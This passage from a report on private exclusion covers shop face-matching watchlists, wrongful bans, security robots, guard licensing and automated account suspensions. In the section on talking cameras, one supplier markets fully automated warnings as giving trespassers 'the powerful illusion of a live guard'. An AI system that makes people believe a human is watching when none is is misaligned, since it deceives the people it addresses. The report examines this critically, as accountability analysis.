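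Local authorities can also bargain for public access. Since 1961 New York's zoning rules have let developers build larger buildings in return for plazas that must stay open to the public. Under London's planning policy, managers of new public spaces, whoever owns them, should keep only the rules needed for safety. An authority has most leverage before it sells land or approves a building. In the Appleby case, the British government pointed out that councils selling land had no duty to seek a walkways agreement, and Washington's council had not obtained one.

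### Online services

Owners of online services grant permission through an account and withdraw it by closing the account. Users have argued that the First Amendment should bind the largest services as it bound the company town of Chickasaw, Alabama, in Marsh v. Alabama (1946), but American courts have disagreed.

The owner in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) had closer ties to government than any social media company has. New York City had chosen a private non-profit organisation to run public-access television channels, and state rules required it to open them to everyone. Two producers said that it had suspended them over a film critical of the organisation. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the organisation was not a state actor, because governments had not traditionally and exclusively run such channels, and merely hosting other people's speech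 did not make it one. A federal appeals court followed this reasoning in *Prager University v. Google* (2020), in which a conservative media group complained that YouTube had restricted some of its videos.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned how far a state may force platforms to keep users' posts. Florida and Texas had limited the power of large platforms to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that a company expresses itself when it selects and orders posts for a feed, and that the First Amendment protects this expression. It distinguished *PruneYard* because the mall's owner had not been expressing anything. A state may therefore have more power to make a mall admit petitioners than to make a social network carry their posts in its feed.

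That reasoning doesn't fit some kinds of private enforcement well. A marketplace that closes a seller's account for suspected fraud is not obviously expressing a view, and the majority left open how the laws would apply to businesses such as Etsy, Venmo and Uber. It also left open whether the states could require platforms to tell users why their posts were removed. That question may matter more for accountability than the dispute over feeds, because a company could remain free to choose which posts to carry and still have to explain its decisions.

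### Should owners have to give reasons?

The penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch and Shearing took up the same question for physical places in *Exclusion from public space* (2001). They argue that a large mall that invites people in without asking their purpose is offering a public service, and so may have to ensure that everyone has proper access. They accept that exclusion can reduce crime, but they think that where a place serves the general public, exclusion seriously reduces personal liberty and an owner should not have broad discretion to impose it.

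They accept brief removal for what someone is doing, such as shouting at staff, but object to long bans in almost any circumstances, whether based on a profile or on past conduct. Someone removed for shouting can stop and come back tomorrow, but people can't stop resembling a profile, and a former thief who now only wants to buy food can do little to end a ban. Ruth's case adds the problem of error. The guard can see whether she is shouting now, but whether she stole gin in March depends on records that she has not seen and can challenge only if she learns what they are.

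Some people also need shopping centres for more than shopping. *Quasi-public place-governance* (Dickinson, 2019), a study of seven centres in northern England, cites research suggesting that public spending cuts and the closure of community facilities have led vulnerable people to seek refuge in such places. Managers there can impose dress codes and bans as private decisions.

Defenders of owners base the power to exclude on property rights. The legal scholar Richard Epstein finds it hard to see how property is private if its owner cannot exclude people, and David Callies and David Breemer consider the right to exclude fundamental however public the place seems. Owners can also raise practical objections to limits on that right. They have to protect staff from someone who was violent last week, even if he is calm today. Explaining an exclusion takes time, invites arguments at the door, and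 may teach thieves how to avoid detection.

Pfeffer thinks each camp ignores one side of a mall, which is both private property and a public place. He also criticises von Hirsch and Shearing for proposing one rule for every mall. Losing access to the only mall in a small town is worse than losing access to one of ten in a city. He would let each community decide which methods of exclusion to allow, within limits that protect both owners and visitors. He seems right about how much the setting matters, but a local majority may be content to exclude teenagers or homeless people, so protecting those groups would depend heavily on the limits.

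The property argument is much stronger against a duty to admit people than against a duty to explain, because an owner who has to say "we believe you stole two bottles of gin in March" still decides who comes in. The practical objections to explaining are stronger, especially for a small shop, but they mostly concern when and how much to explain. A guard could remove a violent man at once and the owner could explain afterwards. Requiring a shop to publish its detection methods would sacrifice too much safety, but the shop could tell Ruth the date and the accusation without publishing them.

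### When one ban covers hundreds of sites

Most of these rules developed from disputes about a single place. A guard had to remember a banned person's face, so a long ban often lapsed in practice, and the person could go elsewhere in the meantime. A chain with face matching can enforce a year's ban at every branch. If the chain shares a watchlist with competitors, they can enforce the ban too.

Sharing a list of faces among owners makes little difference in English law. Each owner may withdraw permission for any reason, including another owner's suspicion, so even a hundred such refusals are lawful. The number of refusals would also matter little in the courts that have limited owners' power. American judges ask whether a company has taken over the functions of a town, and sharing a list of faces does not meet that test. The South African judge looked at the size and function of one complex,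 whereas a shopper barred from a hundred small shops has been excluded from many separate properties.

The European Court of Human Rights comes closest to addressing shared bans, because it asked what alternatives Appleby had, and sharing a ban removes alternatives. A court that applied the same question to shopping might consider a ban from every supermarket in town more serious than the inconvenience of a ban from one. The banned person would still need to show that the ban affected a protected right, and the claim would be against the government for failing to regulate, not against the shops.

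Mistakes also spread, because every shop that looks for the gin thief with the same software may also stop Ruth, and clearing things up with one manager would not help her at the next shop. Sharing the list weakens the owners' objection about cost, since whoever added the thief had a reason and could record it once for all the shops that rely on the list.

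## How does a shop's face-matching system turn a suspicion into a ban?

The British company Facewatch runs a shared watchlist for shops, including Sainsbury's, Home Bargains, B&M, Sports Direct and Budgens. It sent them 516,739 alerts in 2025, about 1,415 a day and twice as many as the year before, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025*. If the chain that banned Ruth were also a customer, the process would begin with the woman who actually stole the gin.

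### From a report to the watchlist

A shop worker would report the theft to Facewatch, with a picture from the shop's cameras and a formal witness statement. As of April 2025, Facewatch's privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, required the statement to justify the claim that an offence took place and to give reasonable grounds to suspect the person pictured.

Facewatch keeps the faces its cameras detect for up to seven days, so that a shop can report someone it comes to suspect later. In *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026), Sainsbury's tells customers that the system instantly deletes the image of anyone it does not recognise. In the privacy notice, instant deletion applies only to biometric data (the measurements the software takes from a face), not to the picture. Facewatch may have changed its practice in the months between the two documents.

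Facewatch's moderators then review the report, looking at camera footage and witness accounts before they list anyone, as Donaldson reported in *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him* (2026). The campaign group Big Brother Watch complains, in *Private Sector Use of Live Facial Recognition* (2026), that shops accuse people without any set standard of proof. A written standard does exist, and it is roughly what a police officer in England needs to make an arrest. But the police have to tell people why they are arresting them, and normally hear their side before anyone brings a charge. Facewatch hears only from the shop, and sends no message to the gin thief or to an innocent customer the worker has mistaken for her. Under the privacy notice, the sign at the shop door and the notice itself count as enough to inform them.

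An entry lasts for up to 12 months after the last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved a weapon, an assault causing injury or a threat of either. Facewatch promises to remove the record of an incident after a finding of no crime or a not-guilty verdict. This safeguard probably helps few people, since people who are never prosecuted can't get a not-guilty verdict.

The alleged thefts can be tiny. Big Brother Watch is supporting a woman in her sixties whom Home Bargains staff accused of stealing a 39p pack of paracetamol. The group says the UK's data protection regulator had told retailers to list only serious or repeat offenders.

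Facewatch also decides which other shops get alerts about the gin thief. Its chief executive, Nick Fisher, told Biometric Update in 2022 that it shared entries within 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in rural areas. A circle with that larger radius covers more land than Northern Ireland. These shops can't browse the list. They see the thief's pictures only when the system flags a customer as a possible match, along with the type of offence and any warning about violence. The privacy notice doesn't list the witness statement among the things they receive, so a manager at another chain has to take the accusation on trust.

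### From a match to the door

When Ruth comes in for bread, the camera captures her face and the software turns it into a template, a set of measurements. The software compares her template with that of everyone on the local list and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score is high enough, a second program checks the match. Facewatch sends an alert only if the faces are at least 99% similar or one of its analysts considers them a match.

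Under the "or" wording, a match with a high score could reach the shop without an analyst looking at it. But elsewhere in the same notice, Facewatch promises that a trained employee checks every alert. Its alerts take nine seconds on average, so any check by an analyst is brief.

A similarity of 99% measures how alike two templates are. It doesn't mean a 99% chance that Ruth is the thief, because the chance that both templates belong to the same person also depends on how many innocent people walk past the camera. Facewatch encourages this misreading by describing the number that staff see as "the percentage of certainty that the images are a match".

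The guard then compares the pictures with the woman in front of him. If he presses "no match", the alert disappears. If he thinks the match is right, he follows the chain's own procedure, which may mean doing nothing, watching her or telling her to leave. The notice doesn't say how sure he has to be.

After Facewatch reviews the original report, every check is about whether two faces match. Nobody asks again whether the woman on the list stole anything. A careful guard could save Ruth, who looks like the thief, but he couldn't help a customer the shop had listed by mistake, because that customer's face would match.

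Ruth first hears of any of this when the guard speaks to her. She can ask Facewatch for the data it holds on her, but she has to send proof of identity first.

### Three kinds of mistake

Like Ruth, a teenager named Sara was falsely matched, in her case at a Home Bargains shop. Staff searched her bag, told her to leave and barred her from other shops across the country. Facewatch later admitted to her that its software and its "super-recogniser", a person with an unusual talent for recognising faces, had both mistaken her for someone else. Big Brother Watch took up her case in May 2024.

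Other people were wrongly put on a watchlist. In May 2025 the manager of a Home Bargains in Salford told Danielle Horan to leave. When she went to another branch with her 81-year-old mother, staff surrounded her as soon as she entered. She learned only after repeated emails to both companies that the shop had accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet rolls, as Asian Trader reported in *Woman faces humiliation as falsely marked as shoplifter*. She checked her bank account and found that she had paid for them.

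Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old from Chester, had to leave a Home Bargains shop in early 2026. When he contacted Facewatch, it sent him a photograph and an accusation that he had hidden goods in a bag and stolen them. After a review, Facewatch told him he should never have been on the system.

Byron Long's case, in Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition*, shows that proving your innocence can depend on luck. Staff at a B&M in Cardiff accused him of stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit, when he had in fact bought £7 worth of cat treats. Camera footage cleared him, but staff told him it was due to be deleted in three days. A watchlist entry can last a year. If Long had paid in cash and come back a week later, he might have had no way to prove his innocence.

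In most of the Sainsbury's cases, staff approached the wrong person. Early in 2026, three employees at the Elephant and Castle branch ordered Warren Rajah out of the shop. Sainsbury's told Asian Trader that the system had detected a real offender entering and that staff had then approached the wrong man. In August, managers at the East Dulwich branch refused to serve Matt Arnold, who was waiting at a self-service checkout for someone to approve his alcohol. According to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*, Arnold pointed out that shoplifters don't scan a lot of shopping and their own loyalty card. Facewatch said it had sent a correct alert and that the shop had mishandled and miscommunicated it.

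Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports two more cases that followed in the autumn. On 24 October, staff at Canada Water told Oleh Sinkevych to leave and refused to say why. On 7 November, several guards escorted Monia Indge, a former teacher with terminal cancer, out of the Bromley branch and told her that she was "banned for life". A member of staff had mistaken her for the person in an alert. Such a mistake is plausible in a large supermarket, where the person who set off the alert at the door may be several aisles away by the time staff start looking.

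Some cases are harder to classify. For example, staff at a Budgens wrongly took Lavinia McIntyre, a former police officer, for a shoplifter, according to Big Brother Watch's summary of a *Financial Times* report (2026). TechRadar's report describes a man who was afraid to enter a shop after going to Home Bargains for vitamins.

Sara's is the only admitted false match among these cases, but that is weak evidence that false matches are rare. The cases became public because someone persisted, complained or went to a journalist. Whether a case is classed as a false match or a staff mistake also depends largely on the companies, since they hold the alerts and the shopper doesn't. A company that sells face matching would rather report a mistake by shop staff than one by its software.

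### Who took the blame

After Horan complained, Facewatch announced that there had been "no error whatsoever with our facial recognition technology" and blamed the store. The software had indeed recognised her correctly, but Facewatch had put her on the list, and it promises in its own notice to review every incident. Facewatch did remove Horan once it learned that she had paid. But a reviewer can't tell from a witness statement whether a customer paid, because the shop holds the payment records. Unless Facewatch's reviewers ask for those records, they can't catch the sort of mistake that Home Bargains made.

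Sainsbury's also blamed its own staff rather than the technology, and its statement about Arnold repeated that the system was 99.98% accurate. Blaming "human error" suited both companies because it put the fault on a few employees, even though the companies had set up the process that sent those employees to confront customers because of an alert. Facewatch suspended alerts to the East Dulwich shop while Sainsbury's reviewed what had happened. Sainsbury's said it asks for this when it receives a complaint.

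By November, Facewatch had softened its position a little. It still said the system had flagged the right people in the Indge and Sinkevych cases, but it called the human check an important safeguard and added that "we share responsibility for making sure it works every time".

The shoppers had to work out whom to ask. Staff sent Rajah to Facewatch, which asked for photographs of him and his passport, then confirmed that he was not on its database. This was correct but didn't help him, because the shop had made the mistake. Indge was directed to a QR code on a poster in the shop window, which led to Facewatch's website, and she waited ten days for the supermarket to apologise. When staff approach the wrong person, Facewatch may hold no record to correct, and sending the customer there only delays an answer. Sainsbury's offered Indge and Sinkevych vouchers for £150 each, and B&M had offered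 Long £25.

### What does 99.98% accuracy mean?

A hypothetical supermarket has 10,000 visitors a day, ten of whom are on its watchlist. The system recognizes 90% of those ten, which gives nine correct alerts. If it also wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 of the other 9,990 visitors, it produces about ten false alerts, so more than half of the alerts are about the wrong person. If it wrongly matches 1 in 10,000, there is about one false alert a day.

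| Alerts per day (illustrative) | False-match rate of 1 in 1,000 | False-match rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches, one shop | 9 | 9 |
| False matches, one shop | about 10 | about 1 |
| Correct matches, 200 shops | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| False matches, 200 shops | about 2,000 | about 200 |

If 5% of watchlist entries are wrong, and wrongly listed people shop as often as the others, 90 of the 1,800 correct matches a day in the 200 shops would be people like Horan. Even at the lower false-match rate, which adds 200 false matches, the system would flag about 290 innocent people a day. Better software could remove the 200 false matches but not the 90 matches to wrong entries. If it caught every listed person instead of 90% of them, those 90 would rise to 100.

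Sharing entries also makes false matches more likely, because it adds faces to the local list and the software compares each visitor with every face on it. If the chance of confusing any two people is one in a million, a visitor has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match against a list of 100 faces, and about 1 in 1,000 against a list of 1,000.

Facewatch's actual figures look much better than those in the worse column. It has more than 125 retail customers with thousands of shops, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. If most of those shops use the system, 1,415 alerts a day is less than one per shop, so they can't each be getting ten false alerts a day. But the total doesn't show how many of the alerts were correct.

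The advertised 99.98% doesn't settle this either, because it could mean several things. It might be the share of all visitors whom the system handles correctly. Arnold took it that way when he objected that even a small error rate affects a lot of people if millions visit Sainsbury's every week. By that definition, even a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate in the invented supermarket, because it would be right about all 9,990 visitors who aren't on the list.

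The figure might instead mean that the software wrongly matches 0.02% of the people who are not on the list, which would produce about 400 false alerts a day across the 200 hypothetical shops. Or it might mean that 99.98% of alerts identify the right person, in which case those shops would have about one false alert every three days.

Facewatch gave some support to this last, most favourable reading after the Horan case, when it claimed that an audit had found 99.99% "precision", which in statistics means the share of alerts that are correct. But Facewatch (2023) claimed 99.87% accuracy in live conditions without defining accuracy, and another of its web pages gives a rate of 99.97% for humans and software together. Biometric Update's *Facewatch appoints leading privacy barrister as UK retail facial recognition expands* mentions concern about the lack of an independent audit.

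An average can also hide differences between groups. Facewatch acknowledged in 2023 that many face-matching programs had made more false matches for African and East Asian people. It argued that its main program, SAFR, was an exception, citing tests by the American government's standards institute that found no detectable difference in SAFR's false matches between groups. Those tests are better evidence than a vendor's own claims, but they used the institute's collection of images, so they don't show how the whole system performs with Facewatch's cameras, watchlist and analysts.

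What happened to Horan and Indge would not count as an error under any of these definitions. Facewatch's software recognised Horan and, according to the company, flagged the right person when staff removed Indge. The 99.98% figure might accurately measure the matching, but it doesn't measure a shopper's risk of being wrongly accused.

### What the shops gain

Theft and abuse of staff are serious problems for shops. Police in England and Wales recorded 529,994 shoplifting offences in figures to June 2025, a rise of 13%. In a survey by the shopworkers' union USDAW, cited by Sainsbury's, 77% of workers had faced verbal abuse and 53% had received threats. The British Retail Consortium, a trade body, put violence and abuse at 2,000 incidents a day and later at 1,600. Shops therefore have reason to want a warning when someone who has attacked staff comes back. The warning can help even if nobody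 confronts the person, because a worker can call a colleague over or stay behind the counter.

Sainsbury's began its trial in September 2025 in two shops, in Sydenham and Bath. The company reported that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% and that 92% of offenders did not return. Fisher estimated that Facewatch helped British retailers prevent £64 million of theft in a year, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury’s triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*.

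YouGov surveyed 2,133 adults for Facewatch and found that 69.5% supported using face matching to identify repeat offenders to protect shop workers. But Facewatch's list consists of people a shop reasonably suspects, and some respondents might have answered differently if the question had been about suspects.

Paul Gerrard of the Co-op Group told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that the company had no plans to use live face matching, because he could not see what helpful intervention it would lead to. He also worried about violence against employees who have to confront people after an alert. If he is right, a system could reduce thefts and still make some encounters more dangerous, and a total that combines theft and aggression, like the 46%, would not show that danger.

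The 46% is hard to interpret for other reasons. It comes from two shops, and *Sainsbury’s rolls out facial recognition to more stores after crime falls sharply* (Sledge, 2026) describes it as a fall in recorded incidents, which depend partly on how diligently staff record them. Incidents might have fallen without the cameras, especially if Sainsbury's chose shops that had just had an unusually bad period. The trade body's daily figure fell by a fifth between its two counts, when few Sainsbury's shops had the cameras. Some thieves may also have moved to neighbouring shops, which would help Sainsbury's but not those shops.

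If Sainsbury's relied on the cameras to count returns, the 92% of offenders who reportedly did not return would include any who came back undetected. It is also unclear how many would have returned without the system.

An independent evaluation would need to compare shops that use the cameras with similar shops that don't, and check figures from neighbouring shops to see whether thieves had moved there. It would count violence separately from theft. Researchers could measure missed matches by putting volunteers on a test list and sending them into shops. They could measure wrong entries by taking a random sample of the watchlist and checking each accusation against the footage and the payment records. They would also need a record of every alert, including those staff dismissed, showing whom staff approached and what happened next. Facewatch deletes alerts within days, so it would have to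 keep them longer for the study, or the researchers would have to work in the shops as the alerts came in.

Sainsbury's has expanded without publishing such a study. It went from two shops to seven in January 2026, and its April statement, *Putting safety first* (2026), reported 40, with up to 200 planned by the end of the year. In July it had the system in more than 55 shops and planned to add about 150 before Christmas. Tech Times UK described the rollout to 200 shops as still under way on 30 November, so July's count was the latest firm one at the start of December. Big Brother Watch's *Daily Mail – Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) reports that Tesco will also adopt face matching, in more than 3,000 shops. Tesco's system searches recorded footage instead of checking people as they walk in.

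A gradual rollout is a good chance to run a fair test. Sainsbury's could have put the 150 shops due to get cameras in 2026 in random order and compared the early shops with those still waiting. The comparison group shrinks as more shops switch their cameras on.

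## What rules apply when the guard is a robot?

In a shop with face matching, a member of staff still has to confront the customer. Patrol robots and talking cameras can do the confronting themselves, and only some have a person speaking through them from a control room.

### What the machines do

Undaunted, an Atlanta company, supplies 134 robot dogs to apartment complexes around the city, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026). Hoodline's *Atlanta Robo-Dog Stalks Castleberry Hill, Sends Trespassers Running* (2026) describes them as about four feet tall, with cameras, a siren and two-way audio. When a robot detects something, it alerts a remote team, which watches live and decides whether to speak to the person involved or call the police.

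WSB-TV reported that a robot moved towards two teenagers while a voice ordered them to get back, and the teenagers ran. Operators also enforce the property owner's rules. Undaunted's chief executive, Bryan Dinner, told 97.1 The River that an operator will take the robot up to someone and tell them "that's not allowed on this property".

The robots can also follow people and keep them from leaving. Jalopnik's *Robot Dogs Corner Car Break-In Suspect In Apartment Trash Compactor* describes a night in May 2026 when two masked men were going through unlocked cars in an apartment garage. One robot followed them while an operator used another to tell the police where they were. One of the men hid near a trash compactor, and a robot kept him there until officers came. The robots carry no weapons, and Dinner says they will never carry offensive ones.

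Knightscope, a Californian company, lets its software decide more. Its K5 robot is about five feet tall and has all-round video, a heat sensor, software that detects people, and an intercom. In *Meet the Autonomous Security Force*, the company's chief executive, William Santana Li (2026), describes seven levels of escalation. Robots and fixed sensors detect and classify activity, and AI agents dismiss whatever they classify as routine. If something still looks wrong, the machines can move closer and issue an automated warning. A human analyst checks only what the software escalates, and can speak to the person or send help. The next levels are a supervisor, guards on the site (some armed) and the police.

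The software can warn a person before any human has looked at them. A missed threat is harder to notice than a mistaken warning, because if the software classes a man following a woman across a car park as routine, no analyst will see it.

Li promises a log of every action, which the customer's finance chief, insurer and board can use. He doesn't mention giving it to the person the robot warned. In Mark Bovens's terms, this makes the supplier accountable to the owner, as a guard is to his employer.

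LVT, which sells mobile camera units with loudspeakers, has also automated its spoken warnings. Like Verkada's system, its software mentions what someone is wearing or holding. The company's announcement in SecurityInfoWatch, *LVT releases mobile security unit talk-down powered by Agentic AI*, describes the process as fully automated. LVT argues that intruders ignore recorded messages because they think nobody is watching. In *Eliminate Trespassing with Targeted AI Deterrence*, it promises customers "the powerful illusion of a live guard".

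### How well the robots work

Patrol robots have a poor record. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports that Proof News, a non-profit newsroom, found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015 and confirmed that at least 13 had ended. Most of the cancelled contracts were with Knightscope, but it also had the most contracts.

San Antonio's airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024. The robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way around, and it didn't respond efficiently to a door alarm. The airport turned down a one-year lease at $21,000, about half an American guard's annual pay. Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year pilot in a park after less than ten months because the robot had identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. The robot could have had the same record if it had deterred every offender,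 but the city concluded that it had not fully met its needs.

A pilot can end for reasons other than failure. Salem, Oregon, had no more money for the three robots it used in a parking garage. Complaints about the garage had fallen sharply by the time Proof News asked, but the police couldn't tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices had caused the drop.

Knightscope is growing despite the cancellations. Knightscope (2026) put its third-quarter revenue at about $8.7 million, up 177% on a year earlier. But in February it had bought a company that supplies human guards, so the increase doesn't show that robots are selling. Li told Proof News that neither technology nor people can do everything.

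The Atlanta robots, which depend on people from the start, seem to be doing better. A property manager told reporters that drug dealing and car break-ins used to be common at his complex and that occupancy has since reached 99.5%, according to IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta*. One tenant reports no longer hearing gunshots. These accounts come from a single complex, with no crime figures and no similar complex for comparison. Occupancy is also the landlord's measure of success, and it would be just as high if the robots were driving away residents' harmless friends.

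### How people see security robots, and whether they obey

For *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (2023), Marcu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 17 Americans by video or phone in 2020. They showed each person five pictures, each with a Knightscope robot edited into a different setting: an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street.

Participants generally expected a robot to deter crime. Some women said they would feel safer in a dark car park with a robot than with a male guard, because a machine has no desires and wouldn't grope them. But some participants took a robot as a sign that the area was dangerous. One feared that someone might program robots to target Black people and thought of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black jogger whom white men had chased and shot in Georgia that year.

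Many were also uneasy because they didn't know how much the robot acted on its own or who controlled it. One man, responding to a photograph, trusted government more than business with such machines because a private security company would answer to whoever paid it, not to him. Shearing and Stenning make the same point about private guards.

The study can't show how common these views are. Hardly any of the participants had encountered a security robot. The sample included nobody over 64 and no Black participants, though Black Americans have particular reason to worry about wrongful suspicion.

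People may also say one thing about a picture and do another when a robot gives them an order. Marcu and colleagues review a few experiments on this. In one, about half the participants followed a security robot's spoken instructions. In another, by Hoffman and colleagues, people behaved much as they would with a human authority present, but cheated slightly more and felt less guilty about it. Agrawal and Williams found that how aggressive a robot seemed made little difference to whether people obeyed it.

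Results outside the laboratory are just as mixed. The Atlanta teenagers ran, but in Tempe, Arizona, Adam Pioth filmed himself outwitting a robot that had ordered him to leave, and he often went back to visit it. A robot's order may work mainly on people who believe that a guard or the police will come, which would explain why LVT wants its software to sound like a person.

### Do guard licences cover robots?

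California requires guards to pass state and federal criminal record checks and complete 40 hours of training, which includes arrests and the use of force. A guard carries a registration card, and a uniformed guard wears the employer's name on a shoulder patch. A company that supplies guards needs its own licence, an experienced manager who has passed an exam, and liability insurance. The state's Bureau of Security and Investigative Services takes complaints and can fine guards and companies or revoke their licences.

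The state's Private Security Services Act treats a guard as an employee who works on or about the premises, or in the company of the people they protect. Read literally, the Act doesn't require a robot on the premises to register as a guard, because it isn't an employee. It also doesn't require registration for an employee who operates the robot from another city.

The supplier's position is less clear. A company needs a licence if it furnishes a guard "or other person" to protect property, or performs a guard's services itself. A company that rents out a machine isn't furnishing a person, but the regulator could argue that a company whose staff patrol through robots is performing a guard's services.

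British law applies more easily to the remote operator. Under the Private Security Industry Act 2001, guarding includes patrols and surveillance meant to deter intruders or provide information about what they did. Someone who does this work for a contractor generally needs a licence from the Security Industry Authority, which checks their identity, criminal record and training. The Authority has a separate licence for people who watch the public on camera. But a shop's or landlord's own staff usually don't need a licence, and security companies themselves don't have to be licensed. In 2021 the public inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing recommended reviewing both gaps.

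| Duty | Robot | Remote operator | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background check | None | UK: yes, if working for a contractor. California: probably not | California: yes, if it needs a licence. UK: usually for directors |
| Training | None | Same as above | California: a qualified manager, if it needs a licence. UK: none for the company |
| Identification | None | UK: a licence badge. California: probably none | California: company name on human guards' uniforms. UK: none for the company |
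| Complaints to the regulator | None about the robot itself | UK: yes, about a licensed operator. California: probably not | California: yes, if it needs a licence. UK: mainly about using unlicensed people |

The British badge is of little use to someone in a car park, because the operator wears it in a control room, where that person can't see it. If software monitors the cameras and speaks to people, as LVT's does, there may be no individual to license. An owner who replaces a contractor's guard with such a system would then avoid the regulator's checks on the guard.

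Background checks make little sense for a machine. Training does have an equivalent, testing whether the software can tell a burglar from a resident who has lost her keys, but neither licensing system requires it.

### When a robot uses force

The law on force covers machines by holding the people who install them responsible. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court upheld damages against the owners of an empty farmhouse who had wired a shotgun to a bedroom door. The gun had shot a trespasser who was looking for old bottles. The court reasoned that owners may not use a device to do what they would have no right to do in person, and they have no right to shoot someone merely to protect property.

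Texas is unusually permissive, since it lets an owner use deadly force to stop some thefts at night. But even there, the rule on using devices to protect property excludes any device designed to cause death or serious injury.

A human guard who shoots an attacker can claim self-defence if he reasonably feared for his life. A robot has no life to protect, so somebody who attacks it is damaging property. Its operator isn't in danger either, as Dinner advertises when he says that with a robot "nobody's in harm's way". That safety would undermine a claim that the operator had to use serious force, though the operator could still argue that the robot was defending somebody nearby.

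A guard robot is more likely to cause problems by cornering someone than by shooting them. Georgia abolished its general power of citizen's arrest in 2021, after Arbery's killing, but still lets some people detain suspects, including shop staff and licensed security officers. An operator who uses a robot to hold a suspect beside a trash compactor may need to fit one of those exceptions. Whether the operator had a licence would matter a good deal if the suspect turned out to be a resident taking out the trash.

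### Borrowing rules written for the police

The Policing Project, at New York University's law school, has drafted ten model rules for police robots. Several would suit private owners with little change. Human operators would decide where a robot patrols and how it deals with people, and the system would log their commands automatically. An independent body would set safety standards and test against them. Suppliers would have to support their marketing claims with data, so LVT would need evidence for its claim that describing a trespasser's clothes works better than a recording.

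Another rule would allow only human operators to hold two-way conversations through a robot, and would require them to begin by identifying themselves and their agency. An Undaunted operator could comply with one sentence. LVT's warning would be harder to classify because it mentions one person's red jacket, so it is neither a two-way conversation nor a general announcement, which the rule exempts. A version for private owners should cover any message aimed at a particular person. Otherwise, suppliers could avoid the rule by making machines that can't receive replies.

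Other rules fit less well. The police would have to publish the reason for each patrol location and an account of each deployment. That makes sense for an agency that answers to the whole public, but a landlord with one robot could reasonably object to publishing every encounter in a car park. Keeping a record of each encounter and giving it to the person involved would be less of a burden and would help that person more.

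The Policing Project would also require suppliers to be able to disable robots that an agency uses unlawfully. Private suppliers may be reluctant to do this to a paying customer. In its last rule, on enforcement, the Project suggests letting people sue over violations or creating an oversight body that can redress harm. Without either, compliance with the other rules would depend on goodwill.

### Should AI agents have to register?

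*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) addresses a more basic problem: people can't sue an AI agent's owner if they can't find out who that is. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, compares agents to corporations, which must register a name and an address for receiving legal papers. She argues that if legislators make an agent's user or developer liable for what it does, they will also have to link each agent publicly to a responsible person or business. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, so a government could shut down a dangerous agent by revoking that registration.

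Hadfield's scheme is meant for contracts and markets, and it needs some changes to work for guards. A person who has just been ordered off the premises over a loudspeaker can't be expected to check a register before responding. The owner who hires the system could check, though, and revocation would then work, because no owner could lawfully keep using a revoked system. The person would need only a number on the machine to look up afterwards.

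One objection to registration is its cost, since a corner shop with one talking camera has no compliance department. Hadfield argues that registering the most advanced AI models should not be a major burden, but large companies make those models. For security systems, the supplier could register each product and record the customer's name and address when it installs one. The shop would then have little to do beyond confirming its details.

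The other objection, that registration proves little about conduct, is right. A registered robot can harass people as easily as an unregistered one, and an official number might make it look more trustworthy than it is. Canada's understaffed licensing bodies had the same problem with human guards. Registration would show how a system behaves only if it were backed by testing and a complaints process.

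A register could still be useful after an incident, just as a number plate is useful after a crash even though it doesn't make anyone a good driver. How useful would depend on how hard the owner is to find. It would do little for Ruth, who already knows which supermarket ordered her out. But if a camera tower warns someone out of a car park shared by six shops, that person may not know whether to write to a shop, the landlord, the security contractor or the company that made the voice.

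## What can people do when software closes their account or ends their work?

Someone who loses an online account knows which company closed it, but may not know what they did wrong or whether a person reviewed the decision. Someone warned off by a camera tower may not even know which company was responsible. European law now requires platforms to hear appeals and publish figures about them, so there is much more evidence about closed accounts than about people turned away by shops.

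### From a score to a suspension

Suppose Tomas sells second-hand bicycles through a social media account and posts a video called "How to steal back your stolen bike". A classifier, a program trained to sort posts into categories, scores the video between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles posts that promote crime. The company has set its software to remove anything above 0.95 and send anything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human moderator. The video scores 0.96, so the software removes it. The removal counts as Tomas's third strike in a year, so the software also suspends his account. He receives a notice saying that he broke the rules on crime, with a button marked "appeal".

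The numbers are invented, but any company that works this way has to choose some. A lower threshold would catch more posts that really promote crime, but it would also wrongly flag more jokes about bicycles. The classifier can estimate how likely a post is to break a rule, but people at the company decide how high that likelihood must be to count as a violation, and how many violations should close an account.

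Strikes also complicate the appeal, because a reviewer who watches only the latest video would miss that an earlier strike was a mistake. If Tomas deserved the third strike but not the first, he should still have his account.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a company to explain in clear language what it restricts and how it enforces its rules, including any use of algorithms and human review. The company must also enforce its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights.

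Article 17 entitles Tomas to a statement of reasons. The company has to identify the rule and the facts it relied on, so "You broke our rules on crime" would not be enough. It also has to tell him whether software detected the post or made the decision, and how he can challenge it.

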